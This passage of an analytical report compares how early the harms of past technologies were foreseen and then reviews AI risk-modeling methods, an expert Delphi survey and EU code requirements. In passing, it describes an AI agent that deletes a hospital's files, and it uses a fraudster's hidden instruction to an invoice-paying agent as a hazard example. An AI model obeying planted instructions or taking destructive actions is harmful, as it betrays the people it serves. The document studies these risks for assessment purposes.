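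Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that it is hard to learn much from these scores, because forecasters seldom stated how confident they were and researchers seldom had a simple forecasting method to compare the forecasts with. A high score may also reflect predictions that were obvious when they were made.

The scores measure the share of predictions that came true, but a risk analyst needs to know what share of the actual harms somebody predicted. If a forecaster names ten harms and eight occur, the success rate is 80%. But if 40 harms occur in total, the forecaster predicted only 20% of them.

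The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports an assessment that about 80% of the dozens of predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right. That rate covers only the predictions Wells made, so it doesn't reflect the changes he missed. It apparently never occurred to him that women might take jobs in nearly the same numbers as men, one of the largest social changes of the century.

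### Warnings without action

Studies that start from harms come closer to measuring what share of them was foreseen. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers hazards to health and the environment in two volumes, the first published in 2001 with 14 case studies and the second in 2013. In most cases in both volumes, early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. For nine health hazards in the second volume, including leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT, the agency found that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

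The volumes are good evidence that people ignore warnings, but they don't show how often anyone foresees a harm. The editors chose the cases to teach lessons about neglected warnings, so they were unlikely to include a harm that arrived without any warning.

The agency did try to limit hindsight in the first volume by asking authors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

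The cases are more useful for showing how foresight fails. In the late 1960s and 1970s, New England towns laid more than 700 miles of water pipe with a plastic lining whose manufacture used the solvent PCE. Doctors had once treated hookworm with PCE and described its side effects, so information about its dangers existed before anyone made the pipes. The manufacturer didn't act on it, and in 1976 investigators found that PCE was leaching into drinking water.

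A chemical factory in Minamata, Japan, discharged methylmercury into the bay, and people who ate the fish became severely ill. Doctors at first missed the harm to unborn children because medical experts generally believed, wrongly, that methylmercury could not cross the placenta. If a risk analyst had consulted the leading specialists beforehand, they would probably have advised leaving this harm off a list of possible harms.

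An analyst also has to know how many warnings turn out to be false. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* examined 88 cases in which critics alleged that governments had regulated a risk that did not exist. It found that the critics were right in only four: the US response to swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. The agency concludes that such mistakes are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

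That conclusion holds only for alarms that governments acted on. Some of the 88 cases were excluded because no regulation had followed the alarm. An ignored warning that proved wrong therefore doesn't count as a false positive, although an analyst at the time would have had to decide whether to believe it.

### The record of four technologies

The table covers the main harms of cars, electricity, fossil-fuelled engines and computer networks, and adds chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a narrower technology, for contrast. Each warning may have been given earlier than the date shown. The last column gives the first major law, set of rules or treaty.

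| Technology and date of introduction | Harm | Warning by | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 1886 | Crashes | 1865 | 1865 (Britain) |
| Cars | Lead from petrol | 1925 | 1970s |
| Cars | Suburban sprawl | 1901 | 1935 (Britain) |
| Public electricity supply, 1882 | Shock and fire | 1882 | 1882 |
| Public electricity supply | Acid rain from coal-fired power stations | 1872 | 1985 |
| Fossil-fuelled engines, 1712 | Boiler explosions | 1681 | 1838 (US) |
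| Fossil-fuelled engines | Climate change | 1896 | 1992 |
| Computer networks, 1969 | Break-ins and theft of data | 1967 | 1984 (US) |
| Computer networks | Spam | 1975 | 2003 (US) |
| Computer networks | Ransomware | 1996 | 2021 |
| Computer networks | Effects of social media | 1998 | 2022 (EU) |
| CFCs, 1930 | Loss of the ozone layer | 1974 | 1987 |

#### Cars

The British Parliament tried to prevent road accidents before anyone had built a petrol car. From 1865, the law limited steam-powered road vehicles to 4 miles per hour, or 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament relaxed these rules for light vehicles in August 1896. The same month, a car killed a pedestrian, Bridget Driscoll, in London, and the coroner reportedly hoped that such a thing would never happen again. Crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide.

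At a US hearing in 1925, many experts warned about the health effects of adding lead to petrol. Lead poisoning from driving was avoidable, because an alcohol additive worked equally well and experts had judged it cleaner. The European Environment Agency recounts that the industry, or scientists it paid, did almost all the research over the next few decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people's bodies contained hundreds of times as much lead as before the industrial revolution. In the mid-1970s, petrol was releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the US and Europe.

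Wells expected private road vehicles to let cities spread over enormous areas. He predicted that 40 million people would live in and around New York, about twice as many as live there now. He didn't regard this spread mainly as a problem, but in the 1920s British critics complained that houses were spreading along main roads into the countryside, and Parliament restricted such building in 1935. A forecaster can therefore predict a change correctly without listing it as a harm.

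#### Electricity

Electrical fires are the table's best example of early action. The first public power stations in London and New York opened in 1882, and that same year a British society of electrical engineers published rules for preventing fires from electric lighting. Electric shocks had already killed people working with early generators. The danger was immediate, its cause was obvious, and fire insurers had money at stake.

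The harm from generating electricity with coal was harder to recognize as a new problem, because people had complained about coal smoke for centuries. The chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain in British industrial towns in an 1872 book. Power stations later used tall chimneys to keep smoke away from their neighbours, but the chimneys also helped the pollution travel much further. In the late 1960s a Swedish scientist linked the acidity of Scandinavian lakes to emissions from other countries, and in 1985 governments agreed to cut emissions. Smith had identified the chemistry, but nobody in 1872 could have known how much coal power stations would burn.

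#### Fossil-fuelled engines

The inventor Denis Papin described a safety valve for a steam pressure cooker in 1681, three decades before the first practical steam engine, so the danger of explosion was familiar from the start. The US Congress didn't require inspections of steamboat boilers until 1838, after a series of fatal explosions.

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide in the air affects the Earth's temperature. The result corresponds roughly to the formula

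ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where ΔT is the eventual warming, C₀ and C are the concentrations of carbon dioxide before and after the change, and S is the warming from a doubling. Arrhenius put S at about 5–6°C, and the central estimate today is about 3°C. For a 40% rise in carbon dioxide, the formula gives about 2.7°C with Arrhenius's figure and 1.5°C with today's. For a calculation done by hand in 1896, this is remarkably close.

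Arrhenius was much further off on timing. He expected a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide to take thousands of years at the rate people were then burning coal. At recent rates, it will take about two centuries from 1896. He also thought warming would be pleasant for people in cold countries. So Arrhenius foresaw climate change by the weakest standard, but his work gave readers at the time no reason to act.

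By the 1970s scientists could also predict the growth of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A 1972 forecast that Open Philanthropy lists put the level at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Governments signed the first climate treaty 20 years after that forecast.

#### Computer networks

The computer scientist Willis Ware warned of break-ins two years before ARPANET connected its first computers. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), he described wiretapping, eavesdropping and the theft of files, and asked whether a foreign intelligence service might target a network. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (1970), he urged people to design safeguards before collections of personal data spread widely.

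Few people outside the military responded. In *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, Ware (2000) recalled that a fuller report from a committee he chaired remained classified for nine years. In *Security and Privacy in the 80s*, Ware (1980) said that progress had been very slow and that businesses began to worry only after fires, bombings and sprinkler systems had damaged some computers. Ware's list still covers many of today's attacks, though not every later class of software flaw.

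A criminal tried ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, before researchers described it. In 1989 someone mailed out thousands of floppy disks infected with a program that displayed a demand for $189, but experts soon found a way to recover the files. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how a better design would leave victims unable to unlock their files without the attacker's key. Losses remained fairly small until the 2010s, when criminals could collect payment in bitcoin. An analyst in 1996 could have read the paper, listed the threat and still greatly underestimated it, because the business needed a means of payment that didn't exist yet.

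People disagreed about social effects for longer. In 1995, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT predicted that software would assemble a personal newspaper for each reader, and presented this as a convenience. In 2001, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described such a newspaper as a danger to democracy, because readers might see only views they already held. A 1998 study found that new internet users who went online more became slightly lonelier and more depressed, but these effects had mostly disappeared when the researchers followed up with the same people. In 2004, the year Facebook began, Elon University helped run a survey that asked experts to respond to the idea that the internet would increase trust in society.

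Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, but in 2022 the European Union required the largest platforms to assess their effects on public debate and mental health.

### A narrow technology with an unknown harm

CFCs were gases used in refrigerators, and later in spray cans and foam. The American chemist Thomas Midgley, who had also developed leaded petrol, introduced them to replace refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. At a demonstration in 1930, he inhaled some of the gas and used it to blow out a candle, which was convincing evidence that CFCs had neither fault.

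For 44 years after chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were introduced, nobody identified their largest harm. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and destroy part of it. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that the models of the time had still not predicted.

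Khlaaf proposes assessing AI systems for one intended use at a time, but assessing CFCs that way would not have revealed their harm to the ozone layer. CFCs worked as refrigerator makers intended, and the harm came from a chemical reaction that nobody had studied. By contrast, people identified the worst harms of some general-purpose technologies early. The number of uses a technology has is therefore a poor guide to whether a list of its harms is missing an important one.

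Governments could reduce these harms without listing every use of CFCs or leaded fuel. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the production of CFCs, which limited emissions from every product that used them, including refrigerators and spray cans. Similarly, removing lead from fuel at the refinery protected people from lead in every car's exhaust. The production of CFCs and of leaded fuel were necessary conditions for the harms, and safety cases for AI try to find conditions of this kind. In both examples, however, governments could identify the condition only after scientists had identified the harm.

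### Kinds of harm and amounts of harm

Part of the table supports the idea that people foresee direct physical harms but miss those that arise from widespread use or from the way society adapts. People had warned about crashes, exploding boilers and electrical fires by the time each technology arrived, while the warnings about social media were late and uncertain.

Other rows in the table don't fit this pattern. Some harms that depended on widespread use were still described early. Smith described acid rain before the first public power station opened, Postel complained about unwanted messages three years before the first mass advertisement by email, and Wells described spreading cities when few people owned a car. Damage to the ozone layer is a physical process, but nobody mentioned it for decades.

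The pattern is clearer for the amount of harm than for the kind. Road deaths show why. The annual number of deaths is

distance driven × deaths per mile

According to US government statistics, Americans drove about 55 billion miles in 1921, and there were about 24 deaths per 100 million miles. By 1972 the death rate had fallen by more than 80%, to 4.3. But Americans were driving 1.26 trillion miles, 23 times as far, and deaths had risen from about 13,000 to 55,000 a year. If an analyst in 1921 had predicted the 1972 death rate exactly but assumed that people would drive no further, they would have forecast about 2,400 deaths a year.

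Arrhenius foresaw that burning coal would warm the climate, and early writers on ransomware described the attack, but both far underestimated the effects, mostly because they did not foresee how people would use the technology. The ransomware writers, for example, couldn't know how easily criminals would one day collect money. Adding scenarios to a list of AI harms corrects omissions but not large underestimates, which can distort a risk estimate just as much.

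Like the well-known AI incidents, these famous harms can't show what share of all harms somebody foresaw. They may also make people look better at foreseeing harm than they were, because historians have searched hard for early warnings about climate change and leaded petrol.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

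*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) restates the dilemma and explains why knowledge of a technology's impact comes late. The impact depends partly on whether people change their habits and standards in response. Tracking software, for example, let companies gather vast amounts of personal data because users did not adapt to protect their privacy. No one could have learned how users would behave by examining the software alone.

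There may also be little time to act while it is still easy. Book and Frontani report that the number of web servers in the United States grew from 130 to 100,000 between 1993 and 1995. By then, Ware had been asking for more than 20 years for safeguards to be put in place before such growth.

The table supports Collingridge's claim that technologies are hard to change once they are widely used more than his claim that their harms are hard to foresee. Ignorance explains the delay in acting on CFCs, but in 1925, when few cars and refineries depended on lead, experts knew enough about it to choose the other additive. For half of the harms in the table, more than 25 years passed between the warning and the action. In several of those cases, the main obstacle was that people with the power to act were not persuaded by the warning or had reasons not to listen. Electrical engineers, by contrast,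 wrote their fire rules when there were very few buildings to rewire.

Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and preferring technologies that people can correct later. In the lessons from its first volume, the European Environment Agency also recommends diverse and adaptable technologies, so that surprises do less harm. Correction worked reasonably well for lead in the air. The amount in children's blood fell quickly as countries phased out leaded petrol, although much of the lead is still in the soil. Most of the harms in the table grew over years or decades, which gave people time to measure them and respond.

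## Attempts to model AI risk in full and what experts say of their coverage

Analysts build risk models so that people can act before harm occurs. Since 2025, several groups have tried to build them for general-purpose AI. The groups concede that their models are incomplete, so it matters how they chose what to include and how they handled what they left out.

### An index of the system

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. Their framework, PRA for AI, therefore starts from the properties of the AI system instead of chosen scenarios. Assessors work through four categories: capabilities (such as planning), domain knowledge (such as cybersecurity), affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act), and the parts of society or nature it could affect. Each category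 divides into groups, then single "aspects", then individual hazards.

Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, hold everything else fixed and ask what new harms become possible. In the earlier example of an agent that pays a firm's invoices, access to the bank account is an affordance. An assessor who supposed that the agent could pay any amount to anyone might well think of the fraudster's hidden instruction, even if nobody had yet reported such a fraud.

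Assessors also have to consider the harm an AI agent could cause by doing its task well, as well as the harm from its mistakes. An agent might follow a fraudster's instructions perfectly, or it might misread $500.00 as $50,000. Wisakanto and colleagues think existing tests concentrate on mistakes, although highly capable systems may do more damage by succeeding at something harmful.

After assessors find a hazard, they trace the steps from it to a harm, then assign that harm to one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The likelihood bands range from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion. Such wide bands suit events with no track record, for which a precise figure would be misleading.

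The framework's summary reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that milder ones can't dilute it, whereas a classical PRA using Kaplan and Garrick's method adds the scenarios up. Suppose assessors find 1,000 independent scenarios for a catastrophe, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The chance that at least one occurs is about 10%, but the highest single entry is still one in 10,000. A reader could estimate the sum from a separate table that counts the scenarios in each band, but someone who looked only at the highest risk level could miss most of the risk even if the list were complete.

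Wisakanto and colleagues claim broad coverage for the upper levels of their index, but describe the individual hazards at the bottom as examples that assessors must add to for each system. They chose breadth over detail because "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They warn that assessors may fixate on the categories they are given, and that the method can't guarantee safety or fully deal with unknown unknowns. The method has no general rule for when an assessor has searched an aspect thoroughly enough.

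An index probably helps people notice more possible harms, much as a checklist helps a pilot, but there is little published evidence for this. Experts who reviewed the framework liked its structure, but the workbook was an early version undergoing its first user tests, and studies of its coverage were left for later. A good test would give the same AI system to teams with and without the workbook, then compare the harms they listed with those that later occurred.

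### A few scenarios in depth

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, describes each scenario by its actor, its target and its "vector", or type of attack. In the paper's cybersecurity example, these combine in 560 ways. The researchers reduce the number by dropping unrealistic combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site, and by favouring attacks that have been common in the past and that AI seems likely to assist.

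For each remaining scenario they estimate

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50%, the success rate from 2% to 3% and the damage by 20%. The total rises by a factor of

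1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.24

to about $65 million, although no single factor grew by more than half. A capability test that looked at one factor at a time could easily make the change seem minor.

Historical data provide baseline estimates for attacks without AI. Experts then estimate how much AI changes each factor, using benchmark tasks to measure AI capability. For example, they might suppose that a particular coding task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model is to write working malware. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range, discusses the answers with the others and revises them. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and calculates the damage. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are.

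The researchers tested their review process by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and checked whether an expert notices a wrong number, which is much easier than noticing a missing scenario.

Risk models of this type normally include a "leak" term, the probability that an event happens by a route the analysts left out. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity and say they don't claim to have included every route.

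As with the unmodeled remainder, the omission matters most when the estimated risk is low. If an unlisted route worked 5% of the time, independently of the listed ones, it would raise an intruder's chance of getting into a poorly defended firm from 28% to about 32%, but at a well-defended firm it could raise the chance from 0.3% to 5.3%.

Even a realistic leak term would cover only missing routes within a scenario. It would add nothing for scenarios that the researchers never modeled.

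### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion report from the same group, used the method to build nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from attacks being more likely to succeed, and in others from more attacks or more damage per attack.

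The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so finding that it helped in seven out of nine doesn't mean that it helps with 78% of cyberattacks. The nine are also a tiny share of the possible combinations, although a small share could still cause most of the damage. The methodology paper argues that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The history of software security supports this for periods of a year or two, though criminals could switch to other attacks sooner if defenders blocked the nine modeled ones.

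The risk models also have gaps unrelated to the number of scenarios. They express all harm in dollars, so they capture deaths or distress poorly. The researchers used two benchmarks of technical skill to estimate AI's effect. They had no suitable benchmark for AI's ability to deceive people, although phishing is one of their scenarios.

Expert time also limits coverage. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario. To cover more, Murray and colleagues had language models simulate experts. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human ones, and the gap grew as the benchmark task got harder. Automation may therefore make a longer list feasible but its entries less reliable. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions and present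 them for other experts to dispute.

### Why a lower bound can still be useful

A 2026 workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. In their paper on the workshop, Jackson and colleagues write that the open-ended abilities of AI systems lead to "novel and difficult-to-enumerate failure modes". They conclude that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because each covers a fraction of the possible scenarios. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where the categories are relatively mature. The paper's co-authors include Murray and Wisakanto, who helped build the two methods described above.

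Suppose a risk model estimates expected damage at $40 million a year but leaves out scenarios that would add $60 million. A regulator with a limit of $50 million would approve the system, although the true figure is $100 million. The model could still help the regulator choose between two safeguards, one that prevents $10 million of the modeled damage and one that prevents $4 million. If neither affects the missing scenarios, the first prevents $6 million more, however much damage those scenarios add. This is why Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds, such as the $40 million estimate, more suitable for comparing safeguards than for certifying that a system is safe.

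The comparison can still be wrong. If the second safeguard also prevents a fifth of the damage missing from the model, it saves $16 million in total and is the better choice. General precautions, such as limits on what an agent may do, therefore tend to look worse in an incomplete risk model than defences designed for the listed attacks. Adaptive adversaries make the error worse by switching to attacks the chosen safeguard doesn't cover.

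An incomplete total can be too high if experts overestimate the listed scenarios by more than the missing ones would add. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can check estimates of AI catastrophes against past outcomes, so the size and even the direction of the error may be unknown.

### What 272 experts expect

Another way to cover more harms is to ask experts about broad kinds of harm instead of tracing each chain of events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the 24 risk categories of the MIT repository. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, participants gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw one another's answers and could revise their own. Each estimated severity only for risks within their expertise.

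A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If they took practical, cost-effective precautions, it was still at least 5% for all 24. The table lists four of the highest-rated risks.

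| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

A reader might want to add up the rows, as in the event tree for invoice fraud, but 18 risks at 10% each would come to 180%. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

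1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the same events accounted for all of the estimates, the combined probability might be no higher than the largest one, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows.

The researchers describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not verified frequencies. The threshold also covers both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, although the loss is far less extreme. Participants may have imagined different precautions because the researchers described them only briefly.

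Even if the estimates are lowered substantially to account for these problems, they are high enough to justify action without a complete list. But precautions that work against the listed scenarios could fail against missing ones, and a developer that had reduced the listed risks might still be wrong to call its system safe.

### The legal duty to look further

The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four named risks and look for others. The four they must always assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To find others, they must list the risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, considering what they know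 about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents. They then analyse the list, decide which risks are systemic and develop scenarios for each.

The code therefore requires a search by a defined process, and a developer could follow that process carefully and still miss something. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modeling without defining them. Of the two methods above, an index like that of Wisakanto and colleagues is better suited to the search. SaferAI's researchers intend their method to cover the four named risks, but they don't claim that it covers diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market, which a wider search might well find.

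### Ways of living with an open list

A developer can shorten the list of possible harms by restricting what the system is for. Khlaaf proposes doing this by assessing one operating domain at a time, which is the most convincing option where someone can enforce the restriction. For example, a hospital might let staff use an AI model only through a form for summarizing discharge notes. If it gives them an open chat window, some will soon ask about drug doses, and the assessment will no longer cover what the system does.

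Wisakanto and colleagues make a related criticism of safety cases. Developers who want a manageable argument may assume a context narrower than the real one, which excludes some risks by definition. Restricting the system to a narrow context also removes much of what people want from a general-purpose system, and anyone who steals the model's weights can ignore the restriction.

Analysts can instead keep the system general and add an explicit allowance for omissions, as Kaplan and Garrick did with their row labelled "other". Any good-faith estimate above zero is probably closer to the truth than leaving the row out, but choosing one is difficult. A regulator might tell developers to double their estimates, but doubling assumes that the missing risk rises and falls with the listed risk. Suppose each is 4%, so doubling gives the correct total of 8%. If a developer then cuts the listed risk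 to 1%, it will report 2%, although the true total is still about 5%. Adding a fixed amount avoids this problem, but no one has the data to set that amount, and developers and their critics would have reasons to prefer different numbers.

Participants in the 2026 workshop favoured using several risk models in parallel. If models built on different assumptions rank the same safeguard first, a policymaker can have more confidence in that safeguard, even when the models' totals disagree. Where the models diverge, analysts learn which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues compare this approach to weather forecasting, where statisticians combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well.

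Weather forecasters can calculate those weights because they learn each day what the weather was, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Agreement between risk models is also weak evidence if the teams think alike, as with overlapping lists of harms, and averaging the models won't add a scenario that all of them omit.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. They want the same for AI, but acknowledge that developers can't yet provide strong guarantees about models whose inner workings they don't understand. For now, most guarantees have to come from simpler systems around the model, such as the bank's limit on payments, and each covers only the harm its designers had in mind.

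Resilience requires the least foresight because many different causes lead to the same few kinds of disruption. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week will cope better with a cyberattack, a faulty update or an AI agent that deletes its files, and its managers don't have to predict which will happen. Governments can support this with spare capacity, backups and rapid reporting of incidents.

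But people can't recover from everything, and working from paper records for a week doesn't undo a leak of patients' data. Relying on resilience can also shift the burden of dealing with AI's harms onto the people who suffer them. The experts in the Delphi study rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. A policy that relied on hospitals and households to prepare for unexpected harms would give developers less reason to prevent them.
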